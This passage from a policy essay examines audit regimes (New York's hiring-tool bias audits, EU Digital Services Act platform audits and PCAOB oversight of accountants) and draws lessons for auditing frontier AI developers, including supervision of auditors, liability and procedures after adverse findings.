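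Missing data cause a larger problem. In 83% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and auditors leave those people out of the ratios. Suppose another 30 people of unknown sex applied in the example above. If they were all women and the tool rejected every one, the women's selection rate would be 45/130, or 0.35, and the ratio would fall from 0.90 to 0.69. If they were all women and all went forward, the women's rate would be 75/130, or 0.58, and men would become the less successful group, with a ratio of 0.87. In general, if a group has *n* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and *x* applicants are unknown, then

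*s* / (*n* + *x*) ≤ the group's true selection rate ≤ (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*)

On these extreme assumptions, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. When Gerchick and colleagues assumed instead that applicants whose group was unknown had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure was 28%. Even this lower figure makes a reported ratio of 0.85 rather uninformative when many applicants have not stated their race.

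Auditors can also use invented "test data" if there are too few real records, and 16% of the reports did. In some of those reports, the applicants' scores came from a random-number function. Random scores will make any two large groups look alike, whatever the tool does to real people. Auditors who used real records could pool them across employers, so the audit on an employer's website might include little or no data on its own applicants.

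The two studies of the results may be consistent with each other. Wright and colleagues found only nine ratios below 0.8 among 386, while Gerchick and colleagues found at least one in 53% of audits. The 386 ratios came from 13 reports, or about 30 in each. If each ratio had an independent chance of nine in 386 of falling below 0.8, about half of all reports would contain at least one. Some of the low ratios may therefore be due to chance in small groups.

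Even this simple division gave auditors trouble. No group can do better than the most successful one, so a ratio should never exceed 1, yet 54% of the audits contained a ratio that did, because auditors had disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that the rules also let the auditor decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino of the audit firm Eticas, who built software to automate these audits, discuss the reliability of the data and the choice of metrics as difficulties with the law in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025).

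### Auditors' own accounts

New York requires auditors to be independent but does not test their competence. The people interviewed for *Auditing Work* did one or more of four jobs: preparing companies for an audit, carrying it out, advising on how to fix the tool, and certifying that another firm had done the audit properly. They disagreed about whether auditors should give advice. Employers did a few early audits in-house, reasoning that another department was independent enough.

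Getting the data was often the hardest part. The law makes the employer responsible for the audit, but the vendor usually holds the records and may not want to release them. One auditor described having to be aggressive with a vendor to get the data. Some clients had never recorded applicants' sex or race. One filled in the missing data by assuming that half its applicants were women. Some auditors guessed race or sex from names, which the city's rules forbid.

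The rules also give little guidance on which records to include. One interviewee said an auditor acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results", though their own firm would never do so. Clear sampling rules would have helped more here than stricter independence rules.

Eleven firms signed the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected. One firm stated whether each tool had "passed", even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and it reported no failures in its published audits.

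Lenient auditors could produce that record, but so could employers who post only good results. Several auditors said that some clients had paid for an audit and then not published it, and that many, perhaps most, tools on the market have ratios below 0.8. Wright and colleagues also know of one employer that took down a report containing ratios below 0.8. The employer did not explain why, and it may have stopped using the tool in New York.

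Under the city's law, an employer's lawyer could easily justify not publishing a bad audit result. The largest fine is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 for a whole year, while a published ratio of 0.6 could help rejected applicants win a much larger sum in court.

### Enforcement, then and now

The fines might still have worked if employers had expected to pay them. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called the enforcement "ineffective".

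The department had mostly waited for complaints and received very few. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 helpline to ask about hiring tools, 75% of their calls were misrouted and never reached the department. Better call handling would have solved only part of the problem, because rejected applicants who never learn that software scored them don't know to complain about it.

The department had also checked 32 companies' websites and the audits they had posted, and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) reports that the department knew it lacked technical staff and had arranged to get help from the city's technology office, but did not use that help consistently.

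The city accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It promised to route complaints properly, train staff across its divisions, write down its procedures and, where appropriate, interview employers and watch demonstrations of their tools. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* told employers to prepare for stronger enforcement. DCI signed a fifth of the reports in Gerchick's collection, so stronger enforcement would bring it more business.

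Sam Levine, who led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, has run the department since early 2026, and Mayor Zohran Mamdani has given it more money and staff. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to make an inventory of their hiring tools. Levine's plan for AI emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* also requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

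These changes should make it riskier to ignore the law, but Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they wrote in 2025. A few published penalties would be better evidence of change than a bigger budget. Stricter enforcement also won't affect employers that give the score no more weight than any other factor, because the law would need a new definition to cover them.

Connecticut has borrowed from New York's law but dropped the requirement for bias audits. Cunningham and Witt explain that from October 2027, Connecticut employers will have to tell applicants and employees about automated tools. Courts there will be able to consider an employer's testing for bias when they judge a discrimination claim. This gives employers a reason to test and to show the results, which New York's law did not.

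### Europe's largest platforms

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires yearly outside audits of online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, roughly a tenth of its population. Platforms have to publish their user numbers every six months, and the European Commission decides which services meet the threshold. In April 2023 it designated the first 19, including Facebook, TikTok, Wikipedia and Google Search.

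A company can dispute its user count under the Act, but it has to do so openly, whereas an employer in New York can decide that the law there does not apply to it and say nothing. The clothing retailer Zalando reported more than 83 million users and argued that only those who had seen other sellers' goods should count. The EU's General Court ruled against it in September 2025.

| | New York's Local Law 144 | Article 37 of the Digital Services Act |
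|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether the duty applies | The employer | The European Commission |
| What the auditor examines | Selection or scoring rates by sex and race | Compliance with each of the platform's duties under the Act |
| Conclusion | Ratios, with no required verdict | Positive, positive with comments, or negative |
| What the public sees | A summary on the employer's website | The report and the platform's response, with confidential parts removed |
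| Largest fine | $1,500 per violation per day | 6% of worldwide yearly turnover |

The duties range from handling reports of illegal content to assessing "systemic risks", such as harm to children or to elections. The auditor must reach a conclusion on each duty with reasonable assurance, as in an accountant's examination. A conclusion of "positive with comments" means the platform complied but the auditor has remarks or suggests improvements. An auditor who cannot gather enough evidence to reach a conclusion must explain why.

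The auditor also gives an overall opinion, which is negative if the platform fails a single obligation. This opinion is a poor guide to how well a platform behaves, so readers have to go through the conclusions one by one. A platform with 50 obligations and an independent 98% chance of meeting each would still have a 64% chance of a negative overall opinion.

Platforms choose and pay their auditors. In the first round, EY audited Google's and Meta's services, KPMG audited TikTok, and FTI Consulting audited X. Holistic AI audited Wikipedia and also signed a fifth of the New York reports in Gerchick's collection. The large consultancies that audited platforms in Europe had stayed out of the New York market, according to *Auditing Work*.

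Article 37 is meant to limit the influence a platform gains by paying its auditor. It bans fees that depend on the result. For 12 months before and after the audit, the audit firm may not sell the platform other services related to the matters audited. It also may not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. These rules are stricter than those in Illinois.

The first reports appeared in November 2024 and included negative conclusions on some obligations. A platform that receives an opinion that is not fully positive has a month to adopt a report describing the changes it will make in response to the auditor's recommendations or justifying its refusal to make them. It must later publish this report with the audit. It can remove confidential information from the public versions but, unlike a developer in Illinois, must send the complete ones to the authorities (the Commission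 and its national regulator).

The audit criteria are the weakest part of the European design. The Act requires platforms to reduce systemic risks by measures that are "reasonable, proportionate and effective", and two competent auditors could easily disagree on whether a given measure qualifies. The Commission's audit rules require each platform to tell its auditor which benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance. The auditor can criticise those benchmarks, but two platforms with quite different ones can both get a positive conclusion on the same article. Counting negative conclusions is a bad way to rank platforms, because a low count may reflect easy benchmarks or a lenient auditor.

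Some auditors also gave no conclusion where readers most needed one. For example, EY declined to reach conclusions on several of Meta's obligations that the Commission was already investigating. In October 2025 the Commission announced its preliminary view that Facebook and Instagram made it too hard for users to report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions, and for researchers to get public data. The investigation already covered all three subjects when EY signed its first reports. It is understandable that an accountant would avoid contradicting a regulator in the middle of a case, but Meta's users did not get the independent opinion on these matters that they had indirectly paid for.

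In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for its misleading blue check marks, its poor archive of advertisements and its failure to give researchers access to data. This was the first big penalty under the Digital Services Act, and it did not start with an audit. The Commission had published preliminary findings on all three problems in July 2024, four months before the first audit reports became public. The audits may still have helped regulators in ways outsiders can't see.

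### What carries over to frontier developers

The EU's way of deciding who is covered would work well for frontier developers. A public authority could designate each developer based on figures it must publish. User numbers would be the wrong measure, though, because a dangerous model that a company runs only in-house may have a few hundred users. The EU's threshold is 45 million, which ChatGPT's search feature far exceeds, with about 120 million monthly users in the EU according to a 2025 report by OpenAI.

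Frontier AI developers should mostly avoid the problem New York employers had when they were forced to press vendors for data. A frontier developer trains, tests and runs its own models, so it holds nearly all the evidence an auditor needs. A company that builds a product on another developer's model could still have the same problem.

Anyone with a table of applicants can recompute an impact ratio, but no comparable data exists for catastrophes that have not happened, so the measure cannot be used to audit frontier developers for catastrophic risk. New York's experience with it is still discouraging for such audits. Auditors there reported ratios above 1, which the written formula does not allow. Auditors deciding whether a developer "substantially complied" with its own safety framework, as in Illinois, will probably differ much more.

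Publication would be easy to improve. Gerchick and colleagues found employers posting each new audit at the same web address as last year's, which erased the old results. They had 25 reports for 2023 but could find a 2024 successor for only 13. The researchers recommend that the agency in charge keep every audit on one public page. With perhaps ten frontier developers to cover, an agency could do this in an afternoon and would see at once whose report was missing.

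AI developers have just as strong an incentive to hide a bad result. Illinois can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first failure to publish its audit. If publishing the report would cost the developer a $100 million government contract, paying the fine is cheaper. A penalty for each day of delay would help, unless it were capped at a low amount. Connecticut's approach might also help if courts gave some credit to a developer that had published an unfavourable audit and fixed the problems the auditor found.

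Legislators should also decide in advance what happens when an audit and an investigation overlap. There are so few frontier developers, each of them important to the authorities, that at least one will often be under investigation. The law could state that an auditor may not withhold a conclusion because an investigation is open, but may send it to the regulator in confidence if publishing it would harm the investigation.

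## Who checks the auditors, and what follows from a bad audit?

New York's law on hiring software required independent auditors but gave nobody the job of checking their work. Licensing alone would not have fixed this, because a licence only shows that an auditor could do the work when she applied. She may later take on too many clients or stop looking closely. American accountants have had a permanent supervisor since 2003, yet the Colorado firm BF Borgers still signed bad audits for years.

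### BF Borgers

BF Borgers had registered with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), so it could lawfully audit listed companies. The board's inspectors found serious deficiencies in eight of the nine audits they reviewed in 2019, and in all ten they reviewed in 2021. Between the two inspections, the number of listed companies the firm audited grew from 80 to 168, according to the PCAOB's *2021 Inspection B F Borgers CPA PC* (2022). Four partners led all these audits, which left each partner about six working days a year per client.

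In one audit, the firm did nothing to test whether customers owed the company the money it claimed. A deficiency of this kind means the auditor signed without enough evidence. The accounts may still have been right, and the inspectors identified no incorrect opinion among the ten audits. Inspectors often can't tell whether an opinion is incorrect, because they see the auditor's file but not the company's books.

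The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, permanently suspended the firm and its owner in May 2024. The SEC (2024) found that staff had copied working papers from earlier audits, changed the dates, and recorded planning meetings that never took place. The firm's work went into more than 1,500 filings by 369 clients, and at least three-quarters of those filings relied on audits or reviews that broke the PCAOB's standards. The firm and its owner accepted the suspensions and agreed to pay $14 million, without admitting or denying the findings.

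Canada's audit regulator, the Canadian Public Accountability Board, or CPAB (2024), inspected two of BF Borgers' files in 2023 and found 19 significant faults. That November it ordered the firm to take no new Canadian listed clients, hire an independent monitor and retrain its staff. These sanctions all depended on the firm's cooperation, but BF Borgers sent no proof that it had done any of this and took on a new client anyway. CPAB removed the firm in April 2024.

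The firm's clients were now in breach of reporting rules themselves, as Debevoise's *SEC Charges Now Suspended Audit Firm BF Borgers with Massive Fraud* (2024) explained. They also needed a new, qualified auditor before any registration statement for new securities could take effect, according to Winston & Strawn's *SEC Charges Audit Firm BF Borgers With Fraud* (2024).

### How the PCAOB works

Until 2002, American accounting firms mostly checked one another. In January of that year, a month after Enron went bankrupt, Arthur Andersen announced that a review by its competitor Deloitte had found its quality controls sound. Later that year, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act replaced this system with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB).

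The PCAOB (2025) describes itself as a nonprofit corporation established by Congress. The SEC appoints and can remove its five members, and must approve its budget and standards. Listed companies and broker-dealers pay for it through compulsory fees, which totaled $306 million after a recent cut, according to Canadian Accountant.

It controls auditors in four ways:

1. A firm must register before it may audit a listed company.
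2. The board writes the standards for the audit.
3. Inspectors visit firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. They choose most audits by risk and read the parts of the file where they expect trouble.
4. The board can fine a firm, bar an individual or revoke a registration.

In 2025 it inspected over 200 firms, reviewed more than 880 audits and issued 37 public disciplinary orders, Accounting Today reported.

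The public sees only part of what the inspectors find. By law, criticisms of a firm's overall quality controls stay secret if the firm deals with them within 12 months. This gives firms a good reason to improve, but it also withholds the criticisms from clients. The board's report on the 2021 inspection of BF Borgers is dated December 2022, so companies choosing an auditor could not read any criticisms of the firm's quality controls until the end of 2023 at the earliest.

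### Do inspections make audits better?

Some foreign governments have refused to let the PCAOB inspect their auditors, even those that audit companies listed in America. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, compared these auditors with foreign auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect. The two groups looked alike before inspections began. Afterwards, the auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls, and their clients manipulated their profits less.

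Inspectors' criticism seems to matter as well as the threat of a visit. DeFond and Lennox (2015), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, followed American audit firms after inspectors had criticised their audits of clients' financial controls. The chance of an adverse opinion on a client's controls was 2.0% at firms with few criticised audits (the 10th percentile) and 5.2% at firms with many (the 90th). The extra adverse opinions went disproportionately to companies that were misstating their accounts at the time, so the auditors were not just being harsher with everyone.

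Investors seem to trust company accounts more when the PCAOB inspects the auditors. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2015), in *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, measured how strongly share prices moved when a company's profits differed from forecasts. If investors believe the accounts more, the same surprise should move the price further. The response rose by almost 20% after inspections began, which happened at different times for different auditors. Two of the three economists had held research or advisory posts at the PCAOB, which did not fund the study. Investors have money at stake, so their confidence is better evidence than the survey answers about AI certification labels, but it does not directly measure audit quality.

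The published reports are less useful for comparing firms. Zhang and Gunny, in *PCAOB Inspection Reports and Audit Quality*, found that when inspectors reported serious deficiencies at a small audit firm, its clients tended to have worse accounts. For the large firms that are inspected every year, the results conflicted and suggested that the reports did not distinguish good auditing from bad. None of these studies randomly assigned inspections, but together they are decent evidence that auditors work harder when inspectors may read their files.

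### A sudden improvement

*Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) reports that the share of inspected audits with serious deficiencies has fallen fast.

| Audit firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC together | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

Across all the firms it inspected, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board found faults in 46% of the audits it examined in 2023 and 39% in 2024. Because inspectors look for risky audits, the rate for all audits is probably lower. Brokerage audits do worse, with faults in 66% of those examined in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

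EY's rate fell from 28% to 5% in one year, which the firm credits to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) questions the improvement across the four largest firms. Their combined rate fell to 8%, but would have been 14% to 17% if they had kept improving at their earlier pace. The post puts the odds of a fall to 8% by luck at one in 14,000. It suggests that the board or the SEC may have removed findings that inspectors had proposed, but admits this is speculation about a secret process.

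Other events involving the PCAOB give the suspicion some basis. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish it as part of a larger bill, but the Senate removed the clause. The SEC has since replaced all but one of the board's members. It also cut the board's 2026 budget by 9.4% and the board chair's pay by 52%, which SEC chair Paul Atkins called "a crucial check" on the board's authority, CFO Brew (2026) reported. In June 2026 the board proposed dropping the requirement that the largest audit firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*.

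None of this proves that the inspectors have become more lenient. Umesh (2026) reports in *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* that the board has a new five-year plan to overhaul inspections and find poor audits sooner. But a lower deficiency rate can mean either better audits or more lenient inspectors, and outsiders cannot tell which. A supervisor of AI auditors could avoid some of this doubt by re-checking a random sample of audits each year, alongside the risky ones, and by publishing its method and any findings that its board removed.

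### What a certifier has to look for

Inspectors can fault an auditor only for failing to do what the rules required. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants filled with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel in its approved design. About 300,000 women received them. The German firm TÜV Rheinland, a notified body under European law, had certified PIP's quality system since 1997. It made eight announced visits to the factory between 1998 and 2008 but never inspected the business records or had the implants tested. French government inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010.

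A German patient sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was not buying enough approved gel. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test products or read business records. But it had to take all necessary steps once it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. The court also held that certification exists to protect patients, but that whether they could claim damages depended on each country's law.

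Courts then differed, so women with the same implants had different prospects of compensation depending on where they sued. Germany's highest civil court rejected the patient's claim later in 2017, but ruled in another case in 2020 that a notified body could in principle be liable to patients. In 2021 a Paris appeal court found that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

Under EU medical device rules adopted in 2017, notified bodies must make an unannounced visit at least once every five years. An AI auditor could do something similar remotely by querying the public product through ordinary accounts, on dates the developer did not know, and comparing its answers with those of the model she had tested. The law should require this check, because an auditor who skips an optional one may not be negligent.

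### Three supervisors for AI auditors

Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to create an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. It would be a non-profit that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have final approval of its standards. They also want AI companies, investors, insurers and philanthropists to fund separate public assessments of audit quality, which would put some pressure on the non-profit too.

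In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, instead proposed an American standards body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices brokerage firms with their funding and under the SEC's oversight. At first, developers would voluntarily submit their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, frontier models would have to pass them before release in America. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among developers. Fortune (2026) reported that the SEC would oversee the body under a plan described by Bloomberg.

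Under this plan, the standards body would set the tests and run many of them with federal agencies and laboratories. Private auditors would only help. The standards body would therefore be closer to an auditor than to a supervisor of auditors, and only its federal overseer could catch its mistakes.

California has chosen direct supervision by a state agency. Under SB 813, the Government Operations Agency can end the designation of an independent verification organization (IVO), but the law does not require it to inspect any audits. Each IVO will send the agency a yearly report on its methods, funding and governance, but an IVO that copied last year's working papers would probably not disclose that in its report.

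| | PCAOB-style body | Hassabis's standards body | California's agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints its leaders | A government regulator, if it follows the PCAOB | Not specified, but the board would include independent experts and open-source representatives | The governor |
| Who pays | Companies, through a compulsory fee, if it follows the PCAOB | Mostly the AI industry | The state, since SB 813 sets no fee |
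| Who can remove an auditor | The body itself | Not specified | The agency |
| Does it re-check audits? | Yes, if it follows the PCAOB | Not among its stated tasks | SB 813 does not require it to |

Industry money need not compromise a supervisor, since companies fund the PCAOB too. It matters more whether companies can withhold the money. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) proposes that developers make multi-year commitments to provide both funding and access to their models, so that they could not quietly withdraw either. It would also keep industry money away from whoever decides what counts as "safe". FINRA requires its public governors to outnumber its industry governors, but Nguyen and colleagues note a worry that the public members can develop conflicts of interest over time.

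A body whose main job is to re-check audits seems the best of the three, with two changes to the PCAOB's design. It should have access to the developer as well as to the auditor's file, so that it can repeat a test on the model itself. Its budget should come from a levy fixed by law, which would make it harder for a hostile government to cut its funding. The cost should be manageable. The PCAOB's 2025 budget was roughly $450,000 for each audit it reviewed. Even at five times that rate, re-checking 20 frontier audits a year would cost about $45 million.

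### What an audit should change in court

Suppose a frontier model helps a criminal shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient's family sues the developer for negligence. The developer offers a favourable audit as evidence. Under SB 813, if the auditor followed a standard identified under the law, the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the claim. The jury can give it weight, and the family's lawyer can ask who paid for it and what the auditor did not see.

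The bill's 2025 version favored developers more. It would have let private bodies certify AI models and given the developer of a certified model a legal presumption of reasonable care, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*. The presumption's formal effect is smaller than it might seem, because claimants in negligence cases normally have to prove carelessness anyway. But judges might dismiss more cases before claimants had seen the developer's internal documents, which are often the only evidence of carelessness.

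A serious argument for such protection is that SB 813 makes audits voluntary, so developers need a reason to want one. An audit also creates a written list of the developer's faults, which a claimant's lawyer could use against it. Without some legal benefit in return, a cautious company lawyer may advise against commissioning one. A certified developer would also know in advance what the law expected of it.

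However, protection from liability is worth most to the developers that least deserve it. Suppose a pass would save a non-compliant developer $50 million in expected damages. An auditor who passes 40% of such developers is worth $20 million to it, while a stricter one who passes 5% is worth only $2.5 million. The law would raise the reward for finding a lenient auditor by $17.5 million, at the expense of the people the developer harms.

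California's final rule is better as long as nobody knows how often auditors pass bad developers. If re-checks eventually showed that false passes were rare, a legislature could offer developers more protection. Even then, the protection should cover only the risks and period the auditor examined, and a developer that misled the auditor or ignored her findings should lose it.

### Suing the auditor

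The people harmed might also want to sue the auditor, but they have no contract with her, and American courts have long been wary of such claims. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), a New York court refused to hold accountants liable for negligence to a lender who had relied on their report, fearing liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". The accountants could still be liable for fraud. On that reasoning, Larch's rejected applicants probably could not recover damages from an auditor who had been careless but honest.

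Liability would give auditors a reason to be careful even if their supervisor were weak or friendly to them. But an AI catastrophe could cost billions, and an audit firm, like a developer, cannot pay more than it is worth. The threat of a large court judgment may also drive good firms away, or lead them to qualify every conclusion until it is useless.

German law caps the liability of listed companies' auditors at €16 million for simple negligence, but sets no limit for gross negligence or intent. AI auditors could have a similar cap, with compulsory insurance to cover it. The EU's AI Act already requires most notified bodies to carry liability insurance. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would instead shield licensed IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so their main risk would be losing their licence.

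That threat is weaker when there are few auditors. Andersen's collapse in 2002 reduced the five largest accounting firms to four, and regulators have been nervous about losing another. In 2023, Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 over its audits of the fraudulent payments company Wirecard and barred it from taking new listed clients for two years, but let it keep its existing ones. If one firm audited four of the ten frontier developers, a supervisor would also be tempted to be lenient. It could instead bar the responsible partners at once and move the firm's clients to other auditors over several months, starting with the developers of the most dangerous models.

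### Safe harbours for honest auditors

Auditors also need protection from the companies they examine. An auditor who tries to make a model give dangerous help may break the developer's terms of use, and the developer could close her account, accuse her of hacking, or sue her for defamation over a harsh report. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked developers to promise not to sue good-faith researchers or suspend their accounts.

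A promise like that helps only while the company keeps it. Brundage and colleagues also want governments to create safe harbours for auditors who follow established best practices, without opening a "liability gap". An auditor who carefully tests whether a model can break into a bank should not be prosecuted for it. But if she skips the test and signs the report anyway, people who relied on it should keep whatever claim they have.

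### After an adverse finding

If a careful audit finds a problem, somebody has to act on it. SB 813 is weak on this point because it does not require an IVO to report its audit findings to the agency. If an IVO discovered that a developer had switched off its safety monitoring, the developer might be the only other party to know.

American securities law has a better procedure. Since 1995, it has required an auditor who finds a probable illegal act at a listed company to tell the company's managers and make sure its audit committee knows. If the act is serious and the managers do not deal with it, the auditor must report to the whole board, which then has one business day to inform the SEC. If the board fails to do so, the auditor must send her report to the SEC, and nobody can sue her for what she says in it.

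AI law could adapt this procedure to the seriousness of the finding:

| Finding | Who must act first | What follows if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Poor records, with no sign of harm | The developer corrects them within a month | The auditor says so in her published report |
| A false public claim about safety | The developer corrects it publicly | The regulator publishes the correction and can fine the developer |
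| A serious breach of the safety framework | The developer's board orders a remedy and tells the regulator | The auditor tells the regulator, which can impose a remedy and a penalty |
| A credible risk of catastrophe | The auditor tells the board and the regulator on the same day | The regulator can suspend the model |

If an auditor disclaims an opinion because the developer withheld records, the regulator should treat the audit as unfinished and set a deadline for access. Otherwise, a developer that expected to fail would be better off obstructing the auditor.

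A public authority should have the power to suspend a release. A private auditor may be wrong, and she has no public mandate to weigh the harm from a delay against the danger of the release. The authority could suspend a release for 14 days on her evidence, but would then have to justify any extension to a court. It would also need power over in-house use, because keeping a dangerous model from customers does little good if thousands of copies are running inside the company.

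Most findings call for a much milder response. If Larch's auditor recomputed the women's ratio and got 0.74, Larch could publish the figure, warn its customers and adjust the tool. Only the employers could reconsider the women they had already turned away, so the law would have to require employers to do that.
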